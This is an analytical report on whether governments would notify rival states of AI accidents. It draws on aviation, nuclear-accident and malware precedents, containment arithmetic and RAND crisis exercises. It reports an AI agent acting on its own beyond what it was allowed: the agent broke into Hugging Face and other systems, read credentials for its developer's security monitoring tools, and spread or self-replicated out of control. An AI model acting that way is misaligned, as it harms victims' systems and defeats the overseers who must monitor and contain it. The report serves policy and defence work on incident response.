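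Beijing has reportedly limited foreign travel by the people most likely to know about an AI accident. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites unnamed Bloomberg sources who said that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced limits since the start of the year. By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips.

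Separate rules that apply to citizens generally took effect on 15 September. They allow exit bans on people who break technology import and export regulations, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

The apparent aim is to keep technology and talent in China. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) links the earlier limits on engineers to fears that Western companies were poaching them. InternetUA reports that official concern grew after the American company Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced it to undo. The limits could also hide accidents, though nothing suggests that they are meant to. An engineer who needs permission to attend a foreign conference has fewer chances to mention an accident there, and more to lose by doing so.

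### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Within three days of the second crash, most of the world had stopped flying the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing's home regulator, was among the last to act.

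| Date in March 2019 | Some of the authorities that grounded the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

The FAA said it was waiting for data. On 12 March its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that its review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for grounding the aircraft, and that no foreign authority had supplied data that would justify doing so. The next day the agency grounded the aircraft, citing new evidence from the crash site and improved satellite data that showed similarities with the Lion Air flight.

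This explanation is plausible. Boeing was not Canada's national champion, yet Canada waited almost as long and also cited the satellite data. China acted first, but it was not obviously neutral. Its airlines had 96 of the aircraft, more than any other country's, so grounding them was expensive, but China was also in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. The order of the groundings fits the theory that regulators protect their own country's leading companies, but does not prove it.

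The FAA's conduct between the crashes is better evidence. In December 2018 it estimated internally that, without a fix, the 737 MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate became public only in December 2019, at a congressional hearing, so foreign passengers had flown on the aircraft without access to the FAA's estimate of the risk.

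The FAA also lacked some of the facts. In 2020 the House transportation committee found that the agency had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing employees, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. A regulator that lacks information can be slow to act even if it doesn't want to protect the company, and so could a government that depends on an AI developer's account of an accident.

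The delay did little to help Boeing. Foreign regulators became less willing to rely on the FAA's judgment, and several insisted on their own reviews before letting the aircraft fly again. The United States cleared it in November 2020, the European Union in January 2021 and China in December 2021.

An AI accident could put much less pressure on the home government than the two crashes did. Everyone knew about the crashes, and any country could ground the aircraft without American help. If only one government knew of a dangerous flaw in its leading company's model, foreign regulators would not act before it did, so it could wait months for more data.

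### How rivals could use an admission

The House committees' report shows how a rival's politicians can use a security problem to push for restrictions on a country's AI models. The committees warn that Chinese open-weight models could become as hard to remove as the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

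These security arguments would have commercial effects, since a ban would remove cheap Chinese competitors. The committees also call for an American open-weight initiative. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), says they examined whether American businesses had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies' costs.

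The security concerns can be valid even if they also bring a commercial benefit. The committees cite a finding that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, and that users could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. But according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees also acknowledge that companies greatly reduce the risk of sending user data to China by running Chinese models on American servers.

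The immediate loss to Chinese developers from a ban might be small. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and the delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told the committees that they had paid the developers nothing. China would mainly lose influence and future income, since some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

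In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The report treats this as a warning. People could use the attack against Chinese AI without an admission from Beijing, but it does not show that DeepSeek lost control of anything. An official Chinese notice that a model had escaped would be much stronger evidence for a ban.

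Confidentiality might not prevent this. The committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report, so a private notification to the White House could reach the members of Congress who most want restrictions. American companies face a similar danger in China, as Alibaba's ban on Claude shows.

### Governments that act against their own companies

The US government has not consistently protected its AI companies. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but in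 September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, Nolan reports. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

The government was willing to damage one of its two strongest AI developers in a dispute over who controls the technology. This was easier because it had other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google. By contrast, the United States has only one maker of large airliners. A government probably has the strongest reason to stay silent when it cannot replace the company involved, or when a flaw affects all its leading companies.

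The dispute also suggests that a government might publicise an accident at a company it dislikes and hide a similar one at a company it favours. A company fighting the government in court may be less willing to tell officials about its accidents, so the government would have less to share with other states.

The lawsuit and investigations that followed the 2026 incidents are further evidence that American authorities will act against their own AI companies. China does the same. In September its internet regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' requests to Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share listing of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

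But a government can punish a company at home without telling other states what the company did. Chinese regulators can discipline a company in private and keep the accident secret, whereas an American lawsuit puts many of the facts on the public record.

### What companies must tell investors

A government may be unable to hide an incident at a publicly traded company. Under 2023 rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The attorney general can delay disclosure on national security grounds for a total of up to 120 days, and any longer delay needs the SEC's permission.

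The rules concern threats to a company's own systems and data. They fit weight theft well, because a developer could hardly call the loss of its most valuable model immaterial. They cover only some losses of control, and they would not cover an unexpected capability found in an internal test. The company also decides whether an incident is material, and it can describe the incident without the technical details another state would need to protect itself.

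Listed companies must also avoid misleading investors about other dangers. In 2021 an American appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing security failures as only a possibility after the company had found a flaw that exposed users' data. Anthropic has warned investors that its models could take harmful actions without human intervention. If Anthropic learned that a model had done serious damage, it would risk a similar lawsuit by continuing to describe the danger as hypothetical.

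Other states learn little about any particular accident from general warnings of this kind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Nolan, however, thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Anthropic has another legal reason for candour. According to its *S-1*, as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects.

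Chinese companies face some similar duties. Alibaba and Zhipu are listed in Hong Kong, where companies must disclose price-sensitive information as soon as reasonably practicable. But Hong Kong's regulator can waive the duty if a law elsewhere forbids disclosure, and Beijing could forbid it by declaring the details of an accident a state secret.

Investor disclosures are public, so foreign governments would read them too. If American officials expected a company to announce a theft within four days, they would gain little by hiding it from allies until then, and would have more reason to tell those allies first.

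## Could an unexplained AI incident be mistaken for an attack?

If a government hides an escaped AI system, other states may blame that government for the damage the system does. They may not know the cause, and if they trace the damage to a company or data centre in that country, they may conclude that its government ordered an attack. This gives a government a strong reason to notify a rival, which is the state most likely to assume it was attacked. No state is publicly known to have retaliated against another over an AI accident, so the evidence for this risk comes from the Hugging Face break-in, older computer intrusions and military accidents.

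### From a break-in to retaliation

At first, the victim of an AI incident knows only that something has broken in. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the July attack and could tell from them that an autonomous agent was responsible. But until OpenAI came forward on 20 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether the agent ran on a commercial model whose safeguards had been broken or on an open-weight model.

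The victim then looks for clues to where the attack came from, and these can mislead. Most of the attack on Hugging Face ran from an unrelated company's systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and the agents kept moving their control software between public internet services. If the unrelated company had been Chinese, the first clue would have pointed to China. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. That guess was right, but an intelligence service could reason the same way and suspect a foreign government.

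A victim that identifies the right company still has to work out what the intruder wanted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. A spy might have done the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, noticed the intruder browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than looking for anything a human attacker could sell. But government spies don't need to sell what they take, so his observation was better evidence against a criminal gang than against a state.

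By this stage, politicians may already be demanding a response. In December 2020, investigators discovered that suspected Russian hackers had broken into US government agencies through software made by SolarWinds. Senator Dick Durbin called it "virtually a declaration of war", and Senator Marco Rubio said the United States had to retaliate with more than sanctions, according to Insurance Journal's *Suspected Russian Hack of U.S. Government* (2020). Legal and cybersecurity experts said it was espionage, not an act of war. The US government waited until April 2021, then imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats, a much milder response than the senators' language had suggested.

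In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, partly through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Some American officials thought Iraq was trying to disrupt the military build-up, but within weeks investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The United States had time to find this out because the intruders had done little damage. If they had shut down a power grid, officials would have been under much more pressure to act before they knew who was responsible.

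### What if the model had been Chinese?

Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, said of the Hugging Face break-in, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." NonZero's July 2026 newsletter article *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes the remark from The Washington Post. The remark is not in an Australian site's reprint of the Post's news report on OpenAI's announcement, De Vynck's *An OpenAI agent acted on its own to hack another tech firm*, so it probably comes from another Post article.

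The remark is a researcher's prediction, and no American official is known to have endorsed it. But Americans might well have been more suspicious of a Chinese company. On the day OpenAI admitted its role, Delangue wrote that Hugging Face strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". An American company would probably have taken longer to accept a Chinese developer's explanation, and the US government might not have accepted it at all.

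A model's country of origin is weak evidence of who is using it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese hackers had used its Claude Code tool for espionage, according to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*. In July 2026 Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the American models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands. Sherman cites this as a reason not to judge a model's effect on national security by where it was made, in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). If investigators found a Chinese open-weight model attacking an American hospital, anyone could have been running it.

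The newsletter NonZero describes how such a mistake might lead to war. In its scenario, someone with no ties to any government uses an AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid. Influential opponents of China blame Beijing on circumstantial evidence, and a rash president orders an attack on Chinese grids. China retaliates, and the conflict escalates to missiles, perhaps nuclear ones. NonZero describes this as unlikely within a year or two, but dangerous enough to justify a serious effort to prevent it.

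Shashank Joshi of The Economist disagreed. He thought the United States was unlikely to wrongly blame China for such an attack, and that if it did, the evidence suggested retaliation would be limited rather than escalate. A second critic, whom NonZero describes only as well known in AI policy, said officials would not jump to a conclusion if they did not know whether China or a rogue AI had cut the power. NonZero replied that both critics were assuming a president who appoints competent intelligence officials and listens to them.

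The SolarWinds and 1998 cases support Joshi's view. But both intrusions broke very little, and governments tend to tolerate espionage because they all engage in it. An AI agent that cut off electricity during a military crisis over Taiwan would be much more dangerous, because officials would have less time to investigate and would already expect an attack.

NonZero's story is also a weak argument for notification, because in it China knows nothing about the attack and can only deny involvement. Notification helps when a government knows that a system from its own country is responsible, and it can then also protect a third state. If an American agent damaged India's power grid and India suspected Pakistan, the US government might be the only one able to clear Pakistan. In July, OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before announcing its role in the Hugging Face attack, according to a person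 who spoke to De Vynck. If the victim had been abroad and had blamed another country, the administration would already have known that the accusation was false.

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. The Accidents Measures Agreement, signed on 30 September 1971, required each to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The state that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to disarm or destroy it before it caused damage. They were to send urgent messages mainly over the Washington-Moscow hotline, set up in 1963.

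The two governments had to disclose only accidents that would have been more dangerous if kept secret, and could conceal the rest. Neither would normally have had to report a bomber that crashed with its weapons in a remote part of its own country, because nobody was likely to mistake the crash for an attack. An AI agreement with the same limit would cover an agent that had entered a rival's military network, but not one that had escaped onto a few rented computers in its own country.

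In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) proposes that the United States and China sign an agreement of this kind for AI. In one of his examples, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China's armed forces that the weapon's behavior is unintended. The same agreement could cover civilian frontier models.

The comparison is weakest on whether the government knows about the accident. An air force usually knows when it has lost a nuclear weapon, but OpenAI took almost two months to discover that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal. A government cannot report an AI accident that its companies have missed or have not told it about.

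Other parts of the 1971 agreement could help here because they did not depend on the owner reporting the incident first. Each side had to notify the other of unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, and of signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information. Under a similar rule for AI, a state that found an unknown agent in its missile-warning network would ask about it before accusing anyone. The other government might also learn from the question that one of its companies had lost control of a system.

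It is hard to say how well the agreement worked. Ruhl notes that most crisis communications are classified, and nobody can know what would have happened without them.

### The Norwegian rocket

A notification can also fail to reach the people who need it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw an object that initially flew like a missile launched from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

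Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the radar crews, so it did not prevent the false alarm. The rocket was also larger and flew much higher than those Norway had launched before, so the crews could not easily recognise it. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching its missiles, because relations with the United States were fairly good and the warning system soon showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

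A warning about an AI incident could also easily fail to reach the right people in time. OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to a public inbox, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. If a foreign ministry took that long to pass on a notice about an escaped agent, the military's network defenders might spend that time treating the agent as an enemy. The notice has to reach both the people who watch the networks and the people who advise the head of government on retaliation, and they probably work in different agencies.

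### Accidents that other states did not believe

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said the CIA had picked the building by mistake while trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. The US government apologised, sent a senior diplomat to Beijing to explain the error, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. The CIA dismissed one officer. China's government publicly rejected the explanation, and many Chinese people still believe the bombing was deliberate.

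The explanation was hard to believe because it meant a very capable military had made an elementary mistake, and China could not check how the CIA had chosen its targets. China's disbelief damaged relations with the United States, leading it to suspend military contacts and some other talks, but China did not respond with force. A claim that one of the world's best AI laboratories had lost control of its own system might sound just as unlikely in Beijing.

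In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India did not use the military hotline to warn Pakistan. Pakistan's armed forces announced the incident the next day, and a day later India admitted that a technical malfunction during maintenance had caused the launch. Pakistan complained about the delay and asked for a joint investigation. India refused, but Pakistan did not retaliate. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, so it did not look much like the start of a war. If it had hit a Pakistani military base, India's two days of silence could have been disastrous.

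### What would make a notice credible?

A government that had attacked on purpose might also claim that it had lost control of an AI system. A notice is therefore convincing only if a government that had suffered a real accident would be much more likely to send it. Let q be the probability the recipient gives to a deliberate attack before it reads the notice, a the chance that an attacker would send such a notice, and b the chance that a government with a real accident would. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack after reading the notice is

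aq / [aq + b(1 − q)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that the recipient initially puts the chance of an attack at 50%, and thinks that 80% of governments with a real accident would send a notice but only 20% of attackers would. The notice then lowers its estimate of an attack to 20%. If it starts at 90%, as a hostile government might, the same notice lowers its estimate only to 69%. The same message could therefore calm an ally but not a rival. If attackers are just as likely to send a notice as governments that had a real accident, the notice doesn't change the estimate at all.

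A notice is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has found the intruder, because a spy whose operation is going well has little reason to reveal it. If only 2% of attackers would send such an early notice, the hostile government's estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 90% to about 18%. A notice that arrives after the victim has published the evidence looks much more like an excuse.

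A notice is also more convincing if it includes facts the victim can check in its own records, especially about break-ins the victim has not yet discovered. The sender gives up access that a spy would want to keep by revealing these break-ins. A determined attacker could still reveal a few minor break-ins to protect a more important one, so the victim would have to look for break-ins that the notice leaves out.

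Help in stopping the system is harder to fake. The sender could shut down the servers the agent is using, hand over the keys to any files the agent has encrypted, or supply a copy of the agent's instructions. If the damage ends soon afterwards, the victim has some evidence that the sender did not want it. But helping in this way also proves that the sender can control at least part of the system, and a suspicious government might ask why the sender did not act sooner.

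An agent's other actions can also help show whether an incident was an attack. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tools. A government would be unlikely to design a weapon that attacked its owner. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests, which makes another accident of this kind easier to believe. Governments that let their companies disclose minor incidents may therefore find it easier to convince other states that a serious one was an accident.

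Outside investigators can also help. OpenAI (2026) had CrowdStrike check its understanding of what the models had done, and let METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. These organisations are all American, so Beijing might not have trusted them if the victim had been Chinese. Experts from a country that both sides trust would be more persuasive, but the sender would have to show them some of its most valuable technology.

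A claim of accident is least credible when the system belongs to an army or an intelligence service. If a US military hacking agent escaped and entered a Chinese power grid, the United States could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the intrusion. China could reply that the United States had built the agent to break into such systems. To prove the intrusion was an accident, the United States might have to reveal the agent's intended target, which could also be Chinese.

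### Giving up deniability

A government that notifies the victim also reveals where the system came from. If it stays silent, the victim may never find out, or may only have a suspicion that the government can deny. An admission gives the victim a basis for demanding compensation or imposing sanctions, and the government cannot take it back if the victim refuses to believe the rest of the message.

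Deniability is most useful when the damage is small and the victim is unlikely to trace it, because a government might then reasonably expect no consequences from staying silent. It is much less useful when the agent has disrupted something important, because the victim will investigate thoroughly and may act on suspicion without waiting for proof. A denial that later turns out to be false would also make the incident look deliberate.

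The government could send a partial notice that gives the agent's addresses and says no state directed the agent, but does not name the company. This would let the victim defend itself and might delay retaliation. But a rival would immediately ask how the sender could be so sure, and the most likely answer is that the system was the sender's own.

A government may also be tempted to wait and see whether the victim notices the incident. If the victim does, the government can no longer report it early, which would have been its best evidence that the incident was an accident.

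## When does a spreading AI system make foreign help worth the cost of disclosure?

Waiting to see whether anyone notices an escaped AI system is much riskier for a government if the system is copying itself. Copies may run in countries where the government has no authority and only foreign officials and companies can remove them. To get their help, the government has to disclose at least part of what happened. There is no public evidence that an AI system has spread this way outside tests, so the case for disclosure rests on experiments, simple arithmetic, crisis exercises and the history of ordinary computer worms.

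### Can AI systems copy and sustain themselves?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent putting a complete working copy of itself, including its model weights, on other machines without human supervision. The weights matter most for containment. If an agent on a foreign machine depends on a model running on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it by cutting off access. But someone has to find and remove every copy of an agent that has its own weights.

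In 2026 several groups of researchers got AI systems to copy themselves in tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) demonstrated this under controlled conditions. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) that used a language model to choose its attacks in an isolated network. Single attacks often failed, but the worm had no central point that defenders could shut down, so surviving copies kept attacking until one got in.

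In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models might be months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices, and that the number of copies might take days to double. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that larger models had already completed the whole process in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics objected that the experiments did not show self-replication because the model in control had run elsewhere.

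An AI system that can copy itself once may still be unable to survive for long. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares two studies that reached opposite conclusions. Pan and colleagues found weak support for autonomous replication, while Black and colleagues found that models fell short on the separate tasks that replication requires. Neither study showed a system obtaining resources, avoiding detection and growing over time without human help. But both date from 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

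Money could be another obstacle, since a system that cannot break into enough machines has to rent them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents designed to buy their own servers with bitcoin. The researchers ran them on replicas of the bitcoin network and of a server market.

A government facing an actual escape could not be sure that the system would spread, or that it would not.

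### What a government cannot reach alone

| Out of reach | What foreign authorities could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud accounts | Order the provider to suspend the accounts and preserve the records | The system may have opened others under different names |
| Infected machines abroad | Warn the owners, ask internet providers to isolate the machines, or get a court's permission to remove the software remotely | Many owners never respond, and laws on remote removal differ |
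| Foreign payment services | Freeze accounts at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Nobody can freeze cryptocurrency that the system holds itself |
| Foreign domain registrars, which sell internet names | Suspend the names, or redirect their traffic to investigators, who can then count the infected machines | The system may not need names at all |

Governments already help each other remove ordinary malicious software. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States. French police and a French security company had found a way to make the program delete itself, and American courts allowed the method to be used on American computers.

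A government can get some of this help without approaching another state. Cloud companies and domain registrars routinely act on complaints from private companies, so a developer could report the accounts its agent is using. But a foreign provider may act slowly if it doesn't know how dangerous the agent is, and only the authorities can force it to act or can enter machines whose owners don't respond.

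The need for foreign help also varies between states. American companies run the largest cloud platforms, so the US government could reach many copies of a system abroad through its own courts and those companies. China could not do the same if a Chinese system spread to American clouds, so in this respect it would have more reason than the United States to disclose.

### The Conficker worm

The best precedent for containing a spreading program across borders is Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, and it infected millions of machines whose owners had not installed the patch. In January 2009 the security company F-Secure estimated that the number of infected machines had risen from 2.4 million to 8.9 million in four days, doubling about every two days.

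Infected machines looked for instructions from the worm's makers at a new list of 250 internet names each day. Once researchers had worked out how the worm generated the list, an informal group that included Microsoft and ICANN, which coordinates internet names, registered or blocked the names before the makers could use them. In March 2009 the makers responded with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, under more than 100 endings, most of them national. The group had less than a month to persuade the organisations that manage those endings around the world to help, and most of them cooperated.

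This largely stopped the makers from commanding the worm through domain names. But the new version also let infected machines pass instructions directly to each other, and in April the makers used this to install fake antivirus software on some machines. The group had much less success cleaning the infected machines. Millions were still infected two years later, and hundreds of thousands a decade later.

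Conficker shows that people in more than 100 countries can cooperate against a spreading program within weeks. It is weaker evidence that governments would cooperate, because they played a small part. No government had to admit that it or one of its companies had made the worm, and researchers anywhere could study it on an infected machine. Conficker also followed a fixed rule, so defenders could calculate what it would do next. An AI system that detected it was being blocked might change its method within hours instead of months.

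### How much removal is enough?

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 copies of an AI system are running and that the number would double every three days if left alone. If defenders remove a fraction r of the copies in each three-day period, the number at the end is 2(1 − r) times the number at the start. The outbreak shrinks only if r is more than one half.

Suppose also that a third of the copies run in the government's own country and that it removes 90% of those every three days. That is only 30% of the total, so the number of copies still grows by a factor of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 in that time. Removing every copy at home would eliminate only 33% of the total, and stopping the growth requires removing half. A state that hosts less than half of the copies therefore cannot contain this outbreak alone.

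If foreign authorities remove three quarters of the copies in their countries, the total removed rises to 80%. The number of copies then falls to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 times its previous level every three days, and would drop from the original 1,000 to about 10 after 15 days.

The government does not need every country's help. If the countries that host half of the foreign copies refuse, 55% of all copies are still removed, and the number of copies falls by a tenth every three days. But at that rate the number would take about 20 days to halve, which leaves little room for error.

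Real outbreaks are more complicated than this arithmetic. The system may run out of machines it can enter, or adapt to whatever removes it. Defenders may also miss a few copies that later restart the outbreak. But the arithmetic still shows that the number of copies can keep growing even when a government works very hard to remove them, so the government should compare the speed of removal with the speed of spread rather than count the copies it has removed.

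### When disclosure is worth its cost

A government should disclose when the harm it expects to avoid through foreign help is greater than the cost of disclosing. Let A be the harm expected if the government acts alone, B the harm expected with foreign help, q the chance that help comes in time, and C the cost of disclosure, including lost secrets, sales and prestige. The government should then disclose if

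q(A − B) > C

Suppose the system would do $10 billion of damage if the government acted alone and $1 billion if foreign help came in time, and that there is a 50% chance of this. Asking for help would then avoid $4.5 billion of damage on average, so it is worth doing if disclosure costs less than that. But a government might count only the damage at home. If that is a third of the total, the government would stay silent whenever disclosure cost more than $1.5 billion, even though the world would be better off with disclosure at any cost below $4.5 billion.

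Waiting for help makes the harm grow quickly. The table continues the example above, in which the number of copies is multiplied by 1.4 every three days until help arrives and by 0.4 every three days afterwards. As a rough measure of harm, it uses copy-days, where one copy-day is one copy running for one day.

| Days before help begins | Copies when help begins | Total copy-days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
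| 3 | 1,400 | 10,000 |
| 15 | about 5,400 | about 60,000 |
| 30 | about 29,000 | about 354,000 |

A delay of three days doubles the total, and a delay of 15 days multiplies it by 12. Waiting also makes an eventual disclosure more damaging to the government. More foreign victims will want compensation, the government will have to explain its silence, and its claim that the escape was an accident will be less convincing. Each new copy abroad also makes it more likely that someone will find the system and expose the secret.

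Yet a government that does not know whether it can contain the system has a reason to wait, because it may solve the problem in private and avoid disclosure. Suppose disclosure would do 100 units of harm to the government, three more days of spread would do 40, and officials see a 30% chance of containing the system alone in that time. Waiting avoids 0.3 × 100 = 30 units of harm on average and adds 0.7 × 40 = 28, so they wait. If they fail, there are 1.4 times as many copies, and at the same 30% chance, waiting three more days would add about 39 units on average, so they should now disclose. But if they now put their chances at 40%, waiting again looks slightly better. If their estimate keeps rising a little each time, they can go on waiting while the outbreak grows.

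A government may grow more hopeful about containing the outbreak because it sees only part of it. If it has removed 900 of the 1,000 copies it can find, it may believe it has removed 90% of them. But if another 2,000 are running abroad, it has removed only 30%.

Officials might also argue for staying silent at first, because they can disclose later but cannot undo a disclosure. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They draw on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that it is worth giving up some benefit to avoid an irreversible loss until more is known about it. Gomez and her colleagues would therefore treat an incident as severe until someone has ruled out permanent harm. Their argument is the stronger one when a system is spreading,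 because if the government waits a month to disclose, there may be too many copies for any help to work.

### RAND's simulated crisis

Most research on loss of control concerns prevention, and few researchers have studied what to do once a system is out of control, as Gruetzemacher notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, and measures of increasing severity for systems that actively resist control. In a 2025 RAND study of preparedness, Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend fast, flexible containment measures and closer coordination between governments before an emergency.

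RAND has also tested how officials might behave. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had acted alone, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult.

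In the second half, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. Players in all four exercises said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance because they doubted they could arrange one in time. In one exercise, players pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and computer networks governments would use to talk to each other.

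The exercise strengthens the case for early disclosure by a government that knows where an escaped system came from. A week of uncertainty allows more than two doublings in the example above, and the victims might spend that week preparing to fight each other. But the players were responding to an attack on their own country and did not have to decide whether to admit that an American company had caused it. A real government may be less willing to confess than their enthusiasm for cooperation suggests.

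*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises that RAND and its partners ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. These are less relevant here because their crisis scenario centred on criminals who used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks.

### Could one country stop a rogue AI by itself?

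If a powerful state could stop a spreading AI system by itself, it would not need to tell anyone. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic methods that the United States might try alone and at short notice. It covers only the extreme case of a system that has spread worldwide and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government.

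One way to counter a spreading AI system is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings might protect many of the computers inside. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war, so even this method would require the United States to explain itself to them.

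Another option is to shut down the internet. Of the 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's naming system, nine are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The United States might therefore be able to disable the system with its allies' help, but a capable AI could probably operate without it. Most of the large companies that carry international internet traffic are likely to be outside the United States, and networks connect at more than 1,000 exchange points worldwide. A shutdown would also cripple hospitals, banks and the people trying to fight the AI.

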